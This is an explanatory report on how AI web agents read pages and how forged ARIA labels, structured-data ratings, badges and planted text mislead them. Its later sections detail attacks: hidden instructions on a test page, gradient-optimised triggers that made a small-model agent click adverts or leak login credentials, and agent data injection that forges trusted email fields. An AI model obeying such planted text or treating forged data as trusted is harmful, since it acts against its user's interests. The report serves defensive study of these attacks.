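# Forged accessibility labels, structured data and badges as trust signals for AI agents

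## How a web page reaches an AI agent and who writes each part

An AI web agent is a language model that reads web pages or data feeds and acts on them for a user. For example, a user might ask for a kettle under £40 with free returns. The agent searches, compares a few offers and, if the user allows it, places the order.

Before a web page reaches the model, software converts it into plain text, an outline of headings and buttons, or a picture. Each conversion keeps some parts of the page and drops others. In some shopping services, a file from the seller replaces the page altogether. A seller writes the description, a developer labels the buttons, and strangers leave the reviews. Many of these people benefit if the agent believes them, and the usual formats include no proof that a statement is true, so a false rating looks the same in the code as a true one.

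### The parts of a page

Take an invented marketplace, Larkfield, and a kettle that a seller called Tarn Home offers there for £34. Larkfield's server sends the page as HTML, a text format in which tags mark out headings, paragraphs, images and buttons. From the HTML the browser builds the DOM (Document Object Model), its internal tree of all the elements of the page, and scripts can go on changing that tree after the page has loaded. Part of the HTML, slightly shortened, looks like this:

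```
<h1>Tarn K2 kettle, 1.7 litres</h1>
<p>£34.00</p>
<img src="badge.png" alt="Overall Pick">
<button aria-label="Add Tarn K2 kettle to basket">Add to basket</button>
<p style="display:none">Free returns within 14 days.</p>
<!-- winter sale: remove after 31 January -->
<script type="application/ld+json">
  {"@type": "Product", "name": "Tarn K2 kettle",
   "aggregateRating": {"ratingValue": "4.6", "reviewCount": "212"}}
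</script>
```

A shopper sees the name, the price, a small picture with the words "Overall Pick", and a button. The rest is for other readers. The `alt` attribute describes the image to people who cannot see it. The `aria-label` is part of ARIA, a set of attributes from the web standards body W3C. Page authors use these attributes to set or override an element's role, name or state for screen readers. Screen readers work from the accessibility tree, a second, much smaller tree that the browser builds and that holds little more than those roles, names and states. An element's name in that tree, called its accessible name, can differ from the text on the screen. The button's does here because the browser uses the `aria-label` instead of the button's own text.

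The paragraph with the style `display:none` is hidden until the shopper clicks "Returns", which is a common and innocent use of hidden text. The line below it is a comment, a note from one developer to another. The last block is structured data, meaning machine-readable statements about the page's content. It uses the schema.org vocabulary (a shared list of terms such as "Product" and "ratingValue") and is written in JSON-LD, a format that sits in a script block visitors don't see. "Overall Pick" is a badge, a short mark of endorsement or status. Larkfield awards it, so Larkfield is the issuer, the party that could confirm it. Customer reviews appear further down the page, along with a panel in which an advertiser promotes a rival kettle.

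### Four routes to the model

The crudest method is to use a text extractor, which keeps the words between the HTML tags and discards the tags and their attributes. It reduces Larkfield's fragment to the kettle's name, its price, "Add to basket" and the sentence about returns. The badge is lost because it is an image. Shoppers can't see the returns sentence yet, but the extractor includes it because it does not apply the styling rules (CSS) that hide it.

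In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test of this on his home multi-agent system. In September 2026 he put up a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI readers. He placed them in an HTML comment, an image's alt text, a `display:none` block, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element that screen readers skip, and a visible note. Some were to create a file or a task, run a shell command or start a second agent. Another was to email his configuration files to a stranger, and the last was to tell him that the £52 subscription was free. The comment and the alt text never reached a model, but the other four instructions did, as ordinary page text mixed in with the collection days.

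Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could write files and send email. Each time the model gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and obeyed none of them. This was one page on one person's system, and the instructions were blunt, so the refusals don't show much. It matters more that the instructions reached the model, because that follows from how extractors work. The planted lines were also easier to spot because they were all requests. A hidden line that gave a different price would have looked like any other line about prices.

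Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for the company's current browser interface, specifies a text reader that returns only a page's visible text. Such a reader should leave out the returns sentence, but whether white text on a white background counts as visible depends on how the developer builds it.

The accessibility tree makes a different selection. In roughly the notation that Anthropic uses, the same fragment becomes:

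```
heading "Tarn K2 kettle, 1.7 litres" [ref_1]
text "£34.00" [ref_2]
image "Overall Pick" [ref_3]
button "Add Tarn K2 kettle to basket" [ref_4]
```

The returns sentence is missing because browsers normally leave `display:none` elements out of this tree. The badge reappears, but only as its alt text. To press the button, the agent requests a click on `ref_4`. The agent's own software assigns the reference numbers, but the role and the quoted name come from the page, so a single line mixes information the agent can rely on with content a stranger may have written. The third line would be the same whether Larkfield awarded the badge or Tarn Home uploaded a picture with the same alt text.

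Developers like the accessibility tree because it is short. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree. However, many sites leave buttons without labels, and the tree may not show that a dialog box covers the button behind it.

A screenshot contains what the shopper sees, including any badge, but none of the text in attributes, comments or script blocks. It covers only the part of the page in the window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting web agents, points out that an agent working from images may have to scroll to find a button that a tree-based agent has already considered. The agent also cannot tell from the picture where a button leads, as Kulikowski and More note in *Build agent-friendly websites*, their guide for web developers. Screenshots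 can also mislead an agent. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists manipulated images and deceptive interface elements alongside hidden text, and a seller with basic software can add a badge to a product photo in minutes.

With a structured feed, the agent doesn't have to open the page. The merchant uploads a file with one row per product, and the shopping service uses that file. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, which covers products in ChatGPT, requires nine basic fields, including title, price, availability and seller name. The merchant may add an average star rating and the number of reviews, but not the reviews themselves. The rating therefore comes from the company selling the product. As of July 2026, OpenAI accepted feeds only from approved partners, which identifies who sent a rating but doesn't verify that it is accurate.

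The table shows what happens to the parts of the Larkfield page along all four routes. The extracted-text column assumes a simple extractor of the kind Saxton tried.

| Part of the page | Who usually writes it | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Product feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title, price, description | Seller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a separate submission |
| `aria-label` on a button | Platform's developers | No | Yes, in place of the visible words | No | No |
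| Alt text of an image | Seller for photos, platform for badges | No | Yes, as the image's name | No | No |
| `display:none` text | Seller or platform | Yes | Normally no | No | No |
| White text on white | Seller or platform | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HTML comment | Platform's developers | No | No | No | No |
| JSON-LD | Platform, partly from the seller's entries | Usually no | No | No | Similar fields, sent separately |
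| Badge image | Platform | No | Alt text only | Yes | No |
| Customer review | Customer | Yes | Yes | If in the window | Only count and average |
| Sponsored panel | Advertiser | Yes | Yes | If in the window | No |

Some agents skip the conversion and give the model the raw HTML, which includes everything in the table except the pixels of the images. This may become more common, because *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. If developers switch to HTML because of that result, their models will also receive the comments, hidden text and JSON-LD that the accessibility tree leaves out.

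### What current agents read

Most vendors now give their agents several of these routes. Anthropic lets the model choose between the accessibility tree, the visible text and a screenshot. It recommends reading the tree first, which often costs less than an image, and taking screenshots where layout matters or the tree has no useful entry, such as when a script draws the interface on a canvas. OpenAI offers developers one toolset that runs on screenshots and another that returns page text with a list of elements, each with a role and a label. For GPT-6 Astra, it recommends having the model write code to operate the browser. The browser-automation project Playwright has a server for agents that uses accessibility snapshots and needs no vision model.

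Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) calls the accessibility tree the "primary data model" of agents. Google has also added an agent audit to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites. The audit checks whether every interactive element has a name, but not whether the name is accurate. Kulikowski and More describe agents that take a list of elements from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then check it against an image of the page. OpenAI used to give site owners advice similar to Chrome's. Its *Publishers and Developers* said that the Atlas browser interpreted pages through ARIA tags and that owners should therefore add descriptive labels. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

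Both companies also tell developers not to trust what a page supplies. Anthropic classes all of it as untrusted input, and OpenAI says that text on a page cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions. An agent can ignore a page's instructions and still do its job, but it has to rely on pages for facts, such as the price when a user wants a kettle for under £40.

### Who stands behind each signal

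A trust channel is a signal that the agent uses as evidence about a page, even though an interested party wrote it. The button's label, the rating in the JSON-LD block and the badge are trust channels. The reference number on the button is not, because the agent's own software assigned it.

Agents have good reason to rely on such signals. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices and stock. They enriched one version with JSON-LD, more `aria-label` attributes, explicit product fields and pages of supporting evidence. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast) attempted five tasks ten times each on both versions. They fully succeeded in 134 of 150 runs on the enriched shop and 74 of 150 on the plain one, and needed about 30% fewer steps on the enriched shop. These models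 are now old, and the gain can't be credited to the labels alone because so many things changed at once. The larger limitation is that both shops drew on the same catalogue, so the experiment only measures how much agents gain from accurate markup.

On Larkfield, different parties write different parts of the page. The platform controls the template, including the `aria-label` attributes, the JSON-LD block and the badge. Tarn Home supplies the title, the description, the photos and their alt text. Customers write the reviews, and the advertiser writes the text in its panel, though Larkfield adds the word "Sponsored". If Tarn Home sells the same kettle from its own website, it owns the site and can write everything listed in the table, including "Overall Pick".

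A browser extension can alter any of this after the page has arrived. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists a "scripting" permission, which Claude's extension needs to read text on webpages. The same permission lets an extension run code that changes the DOM on sites the user has allowed it to access, possibly without the site owner ever knowing. An agent that reads the page afterwards gets the changed version.

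### Three kinds of attack

A false label or fact appears in the field where such data belongs. For example, Tarn Home enters a rating of 4.9 in its feed when buyers gave the kettle 3.1, or a developer labels a button "No thanks" when clicking it adds a warranty. The agent reads the field correctly but reaches a false conclusion. A filter that looks for suspicious commands won't catch this because the field contains no command.

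Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Saxton's bin page attempted this. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* says attackers can hide such text in HTML comments, hidden CSS, image metadata and accessibility tags. The attacker need not be the seller, because on many sites anyone who writes a customer review can plant the text there. If the attack works, the agent does the attacker's task instead of the user's.

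In agent data injection, the model mistakes planted text for trusted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines trusted data as what a tool or service generates itself, such as an email's sender field, and untrusted data as what an outsider can set, such as the email's body. On Larkfield, a reviewer might word a review so that the model takes half of it for a separate comment by Larkfield's staff, or for a button with its own reference number. The agent continues its user's task, but with the attacker's value in a place where only the platform or the agent's software should be able to write.

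Choi and colleagues classify both this and planted instructions as "indirect prompt injection". In their account, planted instructions exploit the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, while the other attack exploits the lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted data. A false rating would get past both boundaries even if they worked perfectly, because Tarn Home enters it in the rating field of its own feed, which the seller is supposed to fill in.

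## ARIA labels and roles: how they are computed, mislabelled and misused

Writing a false label takes very little skill. A developer types it into the `aria-label` attribute, the browser copies it into the accessibility tree, and the agent reads it there. The rules browsers use to compute names determine how far a label can differ from what is on screen, and W3C wrote those rules for a different problem.

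*The History of WAI-ARIA* (Chidlow, 2026) traces ARIA to the 2000s, when JavaScript made many web pages more like applications than documents. Developers built menus and sliders out of generic HTML elements and scripts. Sighted visitors could recognise a menu by its look, but screen readers could detect little more than unnamed boxes. W3C published a first roadmap for ARIA in September 2006 so that developers could state what each box was and what to call it.

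### How a browser computes a name

W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft from March, gives browsers a fixed order of places to look for an element's name. Slightly simplified, the order is:

1. `aria-labelledby`, which points to one or more other elements on the page. The browser collects their text in the order listed and joins it with spaces.
2. `aria-label`, in which the author types the name directly.
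3. The native label that HTML provides for that kind of element, such as `alt` for an image or `<label>` for a form field.
4. The element's content, meaning the words between its tags. Only some roles allow this, including buttons and links.
5. `title`, the attribute behind the small tooltip that appears under a resting mouse pointer.

The browser uses the first source that yields text. A button's visible words come fourth, so text from either of the first two sources replaces them. The browser skips a blank `aria-label` and an `aria-labelledby` that points to a missing element.

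Larkfield, the invented marketplace, might have a form for changing a delivery address, with a Cancel button. The table shows how the button's name changes with its markup.

| Markup of the button | On screen | Name in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Text "Cancel", `title="Close without saving"` | Cancel | Cancel |
| The same, plus `aria-label="Save"` | Cancel | Save |
| The same, plus `aria-labelledby` pointing to a hidden element that reads "Save address" | Cancel | Save address |
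| No text and no ARIA, only the `title` | A blank button | Close without saving |

In the first three rows, the browser uses the tooltip as the button's description, a longer note that a screen reader can read out after the name.

Browsers normally leave `display:none` text out of the accessibility tree, as described in the previous section, but W3C makes an exception for text that a label refers to (third row). A page author can therefore use a sentence as a button's name without showing it on screen. This has good uses, such as providing a longer instruction that would clutter the page for sighted users.

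When a browser computes an element's name from its content, it goes through everything inside the element, however deeply nested. On Larkfield's results page, each product might be a single link containing a photo, a badge and a title. The browser joins the badge's alt text to the title and names the link "Overall Pick Tarn K2 kettle, 1.7 litres". The name is always what W3C calls a "flat string", plain text without markup, so it doesn't show where the platform's words end and the seller's begin.

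### "Cancel" on the screen, "Save" in the tree

Now take both buttons on the address form. A Larkfield developer swaps their labels, by accident or on purpose:

```
<button aria-label="Save" onclick="discardChanges()">Cancel</button>
<button aria-label="Cancel" onclick="saveChanges()">Save</button>
```

An agent that reads the tree gets this:

```
button "Save" [ref_7]
button "Cancel" [ref_8]
```

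A user who has just moved house asks the agent to enter her new address and save it. The agent fills in the form, finds the button named "Save" and requests a click on `ref_7`. The browser correctly matches that reference to the button and clicks it. However, the button's script discards the new address, so the kettle she ordered is delivered to her old flat.

The agent read its input correctly. It might recover here if it looks at the page again and sees that the old address is still in place, but with a payment or a deletion, the first click may be impossible to undo. Sighted shoppers would have no trouble with this form because the visible text matches what the buttons do. A blind shopper using a screen reader would hear the same wrong names that the agent read.

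`aria-label` text never appears on the screen, so one HTML element can give people one version of a button and machines another. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) is therefore too generous in claiming that the tree leaves "nothing to cloak" (cloaking means giving machines one version of a page and people another). The article recommends the tree over a separate text copy of the page, which can drift from the original, because the browser builds the tree from the page people see. It describes the problem better later, when it says that a wrong attribute is worse for an agent than a missing one because a gap at least shows that something is unknown.

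### Roles, states and hidden elements

The `role` attribute changes the element type that the accessibility tree reports. Page authors usually use it to give a generic element a meaningful role. For example, a `<div>` with a click script has no useful role until `role="button"` identifies it as a button. Authors can also override an element's existing role, though Chidlow says they should do so only if really necessary.

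ARIA changes what the accessibility tree reports about an element, but not how the element behaves. A link with `role="button"` still opens another page when pressed, so an advertiser who can write HTML in Larkfield's sponsored panel could present a link to its own shop as a button called "Check delivery date". The states of custom controls work in a similar way. If a script draws a custom tick box for a £6 warranty, the tree reports the box as ticked or unticked according to an attribute that the script sets. The script can charge for the warranty and leave the attribute at "unticked".

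The `aria-roledescription` attribute lets an author choose any text for a screen reader to announce as an element's role, such as "slide" instead of "group".

The attribute `aria-hidden="true"` removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen. Developers use it for decorative icons that would only add noise, but it could also hide a line such as "Returns cost £6" from an agent that reads only the tree. Some other techniques remove an element from the screen but leave it in the tree, because the draft defines "hidden" more narrowly than everyday usage does.

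| Technique | On the screen | In the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | No | No, unless a label refers to the text |
| `aria-hidden="true"` | Yes | No, unless a label refers to the text |
| Full transparency (`opacity:0`) | No | Yes |
| Text placed off the edge of the screen | No | Yes |
| Text behind another element | No | Yes |

Transparent text stays in the accessibility tree because people can still select and copy it. Off-screen text also stays, and W3C notes that it can name objects that are on the screen. With only documented web features, a page author can therefore hide facts from an agent that reads just the tree, or add facts that no shopper sees.

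### Why browsers accept a false label

W3C says computed names should appear "in a manner consistent with author intent", and it wrote the rules for authors who want to help. Someone who adds an `aria-label` usually wants to give people who can't see the page information they would otherwise miss, and the browser is meant to pass that information on.

Labels can help users by adding information that the visible text lacks, so a browser that rejected every label that differed from the visible text would break many legitimate pages. A button that shows only "×" needs the name "Close". A results page with twenty buttons that all read "Add to basket" is much easier to use with a screen reader if each button's label names its product.

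Checking whether a name is true would be harder still. To verify that "Save" is the right name, the browser would have to determine what the script does after the click, and often what a remote server does with the request. The name computation checks neither, because it only takes markup as input and returns text.

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main requirements for accessible sites, include one rule that bears on mismatches. Under the "Label in Name" criterion, if a control shows text, its accessible name must contain that text. The rule protects people who operate a computer by voice. When someone sees "Cancel" and says "click Cancel", the software looks for a control with that name. On the swapped address form, the software would press the button that saves.

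Label in Name is a rule for authors that browsers don't enforce, and it is a poor test for deceptive labels. Larkfield's kettle button shows "Add to basket" and has the accurate name "Add Tarn K2 kettle to basket", but it fails because the name breaks up the visible phrase. "Add to basket: Tarn K2 kettle" would pass. A button that shows "No thanks" and has the name "No thanks, continue without a warranty" would also pass, even if it added the warranty.

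Honest authors often break the rule. Wagtail's developers reviewed how sites built with their open-source content management system use `aria-label`. The label overrode visible text in 32% of uses. In 21%, the label left out the visible words, which the reviewers considered very likely, though not always, a problem. In 23%, the label didn't begin with the visible words. The reviewers judged 34% of all uses likely to be incorrect. The share may differ on sites built with other systems.

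### What an agent did with swapped labels

*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports a test in which Merj, a web consultancy, gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked AI agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

If the runs were independent, 25 failures in a row mean the agent's success rate on that page is unlikely to be above about 11%. That is too low for an agent guessing between two conflicting names. It fits an agent that finds the control by its label and gives the visible word little or no weight. The false labels didn't appear in screenshots, so they would not have misled an agent that used only screenshots.

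The result covers one agent on one test page, so it gives no rate for agents in general. The word "first" also leaves room for a later correction. Merj began the research in November 2025, saw agents change materially during it, and describes its observations as specific to the versions it ran. A scenario that failed in December 2025 may pass now. Merj also sells a service called Agent Interaction Monitoring, and one of the article's two main conclusions is that only task-level measurement on a company's own site can show whether agents complete its important tasks. Merj therefore has a reason to lead with its most striking number, but that doesn't make the number wrong. One would predict the failure from the way browsers compute names.

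Zecchini also explains why such a failure could go on for a long time. When a button doesn't work, some people complain and the site's owner eventually hears about it, but an agent that presses the wrong button doesn't complain. It may retry or tell its user that it couldn't finish, and in the site's traffic records the visit can look like a person changing their mind.

### How often honest labels are wrong

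Merj planted its labels deliberately, but most bad labels on the web come from haste, templates and developers who never test their pages with a screen reader.

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs an automated checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of the 2026 scan, 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure, ending six years of small improvements. Many of the failures leave information missing from the accessibility tree: 53.1% of pages had images without alt text, 51% had form fields without labels, 46.3% had links with no name and 30.6% had buttons with no name.

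In the previous year's report, WebAIM (2025) found an average of 71.2 errors on shopping sites, about 40% above the overall average and the highest of the 29 categories it listed. For *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) scanned 59,400 product pages, which are closer than home pages to what a shopping agent reads. The pages came from Shopify and WooCommerce stores and were scanned in late July and early August 2026. His tools found at least one issue in their most serious category on 64% of the pages, and 96% failed at least one automated WCAG check.

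Pages that use ARIA have more errors than pages that don't, and Search Engine Journal treats this as evidence that adding ARIA makes pages worse. Cutmore (2026), in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, supplies the latest figure for how much ARIA there is, now more than six times the 2019 level. Set side by side, the two years look like this:

| WebAIM's averages per home page | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
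| ARIA attributes | nearly 106 | over 133 |
| Errors, all pages | 51 | 56.1 |
| Errors, pages with ARIA | 57 | 59.1 |
| Errors, pages without ARIA | 27 | 42 |

WebAIM warned in 2025 that ARIA did not necessarily cause the errors, because the pages that use it are more complex. The change between the two years is another reason for caution. Pages with ARIA gained about two errors each, while pages without ARIA gained fifteen, which ARIA can't have caused. Perhaps the tidier pages in the second group adopted ARIA during the year, leaving the worse ones in that group, but the averages can't show whether this happened. The gap between the groups shrank from 30 errors to 17 while ARIA use rose by a quarter, which counts against reading the gap as the harm that ARIA does.

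Some of the harm is direct, though. WebAIM found in 2025 that 35% of the menus built with ARIA introduced barriers because they lacked necessary parts. It also found that 13.4% of images with alt text had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image", a file name, or a copy of the words next to the image.

All of these counts miss misleading labels, the kind of error that matters most here. An automated checker can find a button with no name, but it can't tell that a button named "Save" discards the form. A page with Merj's swapped labels, or a seller's flattering ones, could therefore get a perfect automated score.

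Web authors have also long written some labels deliberately for machines. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, the accessibility specialist Roselli (2025) recalls that people have stuffed keywords into alt text for decades as a form of search-engine optimisation (SEO), in the hope of ranking higher. He has already seen the same thing in `aria-label`, but he gives no count, so it's hard to say how common it is there. Search engines came to treat keyword stuffing as spam, but blind visitors still had to listen to it.

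Some site owners try to repair accessibility markup automatically with an overlay, a script that alters a page's markup without anyone rebuilding the page. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered accessiBe, the best-known seller of overlays, to pay $1 million over claims that its tool could make any website comply with WCAG. The FTC also objected to reviews that accessiBe had paid for and that looked independent. The case was about advertising, and nobody accused the company of trying to mislead AI agents. Overlays matter to agents because when the software guesses what an unlabelled button does, its guess looks just like a label from the site's own developers in the accessibility tree. accessiBe's *The web got harder to navigate this year* anticipates that people will use WebAIM's ARIA figures against automated tools, and points out that complex pages have more errors for many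 reasons. The company has an obvious interest in that reading, but the comparison between the two years supports it.

With honest errors this common, a wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. As an invented example, suppose that one shop page in 1,000 has a label meant to fool agents, and that 30% of the honest pages have at least one label that accidentally contradicts the screen. An agent that flagged every page with a contradiction would flag about 301 pages in 1,000, and only one would be an attack. The real accident rate could easily be higher, since WebAIM counted an average of 25 ARIA labels and descriptions per home page in 2025, and Wagtail's reviewers thought a third of the labels they saw were probably wrong.

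Some labelling errors are more likely to be deliberate than others. Carelessness usually produces blank names, file names and repeated phrases. A label that steers the agent towards the more expensive option is more suspicious, especially if every wrong label on the site favours the seller. But the agent doesn't need to know the developer's motives to protect its user, who loses the address whether the error was deliberate or careless. If the label on a button that spends money or deletes something contradicts what is on the screen, the agent has good reason to look again or ask the user. Software can automate part of this comparison.

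### The dispute over writing ARIA for agents

In October 2025, OpenAI advised site owners to add descriptive roles, labels and states for its Atlas browser. The advice started an argument that continued after the browser was discontinued.

The objection is partly technical. W3C's first rule of ARIA, which Search Engine Journal quotes, is to use a native HTML element wherever one has the right meaning and behaviour. A real `<button>` with the word "Save" on it needs no ARIA, and its label can't differ from the text on the screen because it is that text. OpenAI did refer its readers to best practice, and developers who followed the reference would have found that rule. Roselli worries about everyone who reads no further than "add labels". He predicts that search optimisers will put redundant or wrong roles on every button and link, and that any ARIA attribute that accepts human words is at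 risk of misuse. His example is an `aria-roledescription` filled with the word "free".

An optimistic view is that agents give companies a commercial reason to fix problems that disabled people have complained about for years. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* says that a missing label can stop both a person with a visual disability and an agent from completing a task. Zecchini found that a large share of the agent failures in Merj's tests came from the same defects in structure, naming and feedback that accessibility work addresses. He adds that the benefit to agents is a side effect, and that sites should be accessible for people's sake regardless.

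In June 2026, Apple's Safari team opposed WebMCP, a proposed standard that would let sites offer their functions directly to agents. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the team's explanation and agrees with it. The team argues that an agent acting for a user is "in effect, assistive technology" and should operate a site as the user would. If an agent struggles with a page, the team thinks the fix belongs in HTML and ARIA, where everyone benefits. It fears that the web will otherwise split, with agents getting rich descriptions that people with screen readers don't get.

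That argument is strong for a button with no name, because a blind shopper and an agent need the same word. It weakens once the site's owner wants to persuade the agent as well as inform it. In an early case, *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of how agents respond to online advertising, recommends "hidden labels" so that agents can detect adverts. Adding such text costs the advertiser almost nothing. An agent can read forty extra words in a moment, but a person with a screen reader may have to listen to them each time the focus lands on the advert. Tarn Home, for example, might label a basket button on its own site "Add the top-rated, best-value Tarn K2 kettle with free returns to basket". The agent would then get an advertisement where it expects a description of the button's function, and a blind customer would hear the advertisement read aloud.

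Agents gain one advantage from sharing the accessibility layer with people, which neither camp emphasizes. Some false labels will draw complaints from people who depend on them and can describe what went wrong. Labels that only agents read would not get this check. Judging by WebAIM's numbers, the check is weak, and it burdens the people who have to complain.

It's too early to tell from the data which side is right. WebAIM's 2026 scan took place in February, only about four months after OpenAI published its advice. ARIA use per page grew by roughly 25% in the year before that scan, compared with 18.5% the year before, as Roselli would expect. But WebAIM attributes the growing complexity of pages to outside frameworks and AI-assisted coding, which could also explain the extra ARIA. The larger push may have come later, from Google's statement that agents rely on the accessibility tree as their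 primary data model. In June 2026 Roselli added to his post a remark by Alastair Campbell, who expected the statement to "have an impact".

W3C has started to respond. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a discussion paper from the organisation's strategy team, Le Hegaret (2026) wants people kept at the centre of the web while agents act on their behalf, and defines "users" as humans. *W3C's AI Era Paper* (2026), by the accessibility company Accessibility.build, reports that the discussion paper puts accessibility for people first, warns against bending ARIA to suit agents, and proposes an Agentic Web Working Group. In *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web*, Cornelißen (2026) sums up the warning about ARIA as "hands off ARIA" and stresses that the paper is a basis for discussion, not a standard.

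Flanagan (2026) notes in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* that the draft charter for the new group lists W3C's ARIA group and its group for accessible platform design among those it would coordinate with. She left W3C's October meeting in Dublin unsure whether commercial spending on agents would help accessibility, harm it or leave it unaffected. She is concerned about timing because the standards groups would need to recognise any harm before the technical decisions behind it become hard to reverse. Accessibility.build welcomes the paper's priorities but finds important parts still unwritten, including how a user gives consent and how an agent hands a task back to a disabled person halfway through.

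## Planted text that agents read as instructions or as page structure

A false ARIA label misleads an agent about one element. Text planted elsewhere on a page, such as in a customer review, can do more damage by giving the agent a new task or by imitating parts of the page outline that only the agent's software should write.

### Strings optimised against a small model

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) describes an early attack through the accessibility tree, using text that means nothing to a human reader. The researchers built an agent from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta publishes, and Browser Gym, a research framework that copies a page's accessibility tree into the model's prompt. The model answers with a command, such as a click on a numbered element, and the framework carries it out. The researchers looked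 for strings, called triggers, that would make the model answer with a command of their choice whatever the user had asked for.

They found triggers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method from earlier work on getting chatbots to produce forbidden answers. The search begins with any string. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would affect the output, to pick promising replacements for parts of the string. It tries a batch of them and keeps the one that makes the target command most probable. To find a trigger that works for many requests, the search minimises a sum over many prompts:

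```
− Σ log p(target command | text before trigger + trigger + text after trigger)
```

A prompt adds little to the sum if the command is probable and a lot if it is improbable, so a low total means the trigger works in nearly all the prompts.

The team chose five real websites, including Google Translate, a chess site and a tour operator. For each site they optimised one trigger on 25 user goals, then tested it on 200 prompts with different goals. The lowest success rate was 0.83, on the tour operator's page, where the trigger was meant to make the agent click a banner advert. On the chess site, it was meant to make the agent refuse to help with cheating, so site owners might find triggers useful too. Some of the failures came from requests with only one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the home page.

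In another test, the researchers imitated a malicious browser extension that adds a trigger to every login page. They optimised the trigger on eight login pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent sent the username or the password to an outsider on six of the eleven, and both on three. With so few pages, six leaks would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%, even if the pages were a random sample. The scenario is also a little contrived, because an extension that can add text to a login page can usually read what the user types there, so it has little need for the agent. Such a trigger would be more useful to an advertiser or a commenter, who can add text but can't read the form.

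The triggers failed when Johnson and colleagues tried them on two other small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Attackers can optimise one string against several models at once, but to compute the gradients they need each model's weights, which the vendors of the strongest models keep private. The string also has to make the model produce a command in the exact format the agent's software accepts. The experiment therefore shows how badly a small model can fail when the attacker has its weights, but it is weak evidence about the agents people use now.

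Later tests on stronger models found that planted instructions succeeded much less often. Choi and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 against 935 planted instructions from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, about two (0.2%) succeeded. OpenAI could have prepared for these ready-made attacks, which were written in ordinary language, so a determined attacker might do better. Anthropic says it has made Claude more robust to prompt injection in the browser, but still considers it one of the most significant security challenges for browser agents.

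The GPT-5.2 agent did far worse when the planted text contained no instruction at all.

### Planted text that passes for trusted data

In agent data injection, the planted text imitates the output of the agent's tools. An email tool, for example, returns each message as a record with named fields. The field names, message ID and sender are trusted data, while the subject and body are untrusted. The model receives everything as one block of text, in which only punctuation and layout separate trusted data from untrusted data.

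An attacker can write an email whose body looks like the end of one record and the start of another from a different sender. The email tool has one message, but the model may interpret it as two. Researchers connected ChatGPT and Claude to mailboxes and asked who had sent such a message. Both named the forged sender.

The paper compares this with planted instructions in two formulas. In slightly simplified notation, M is the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text:

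```
planted instruction:    M(I, T, U + A)  ≈  M(I + A, T, U)
agent data injection:   M(I, T, U + A)  ≈  M(I, T + A, U)
```

The attacker can only add text to the untrusted data. A planted instruction works if the model responds to that text much as it would to its own instructions, while agent data injection works if the model responds to it as trusted data. Agent data injection doesn't change the user's task, so a defence that checks for a change of task won't detect it.

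The researchers assume that the website, the agent and its tools are not malicious and work as designed. They also assume that the attacker has an ordinary account and knows the format in which the agent presents data. Finding this format took some work, but the researchers managed it for every agent they attacked, by reading open-source code, watching the agent's output, reverse-engineering the software or prompting the model to output it.

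### Why a model accepts the wrong punctuation

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Delimiters are characters that mark where one piece of data ends and the next begins. In JSON, a common format for records, they include quotation marks and curly brackets. If a customer's review contains a quotation mark, the software "escapes" it by putting a backslash in front of it. This works because the parser, the program that reads the format, follows fixed rules and treats an escaped quotation mark as an ordinary character every time.

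A language model has no such rules and interprets a record by how likely each reading seems. Its training data probably included many badly punctuated records whose meaning was still obvious. A backslash may make the model slightly less likely to read the text after it as the start of a new record, but it doesn't rule that reading out.

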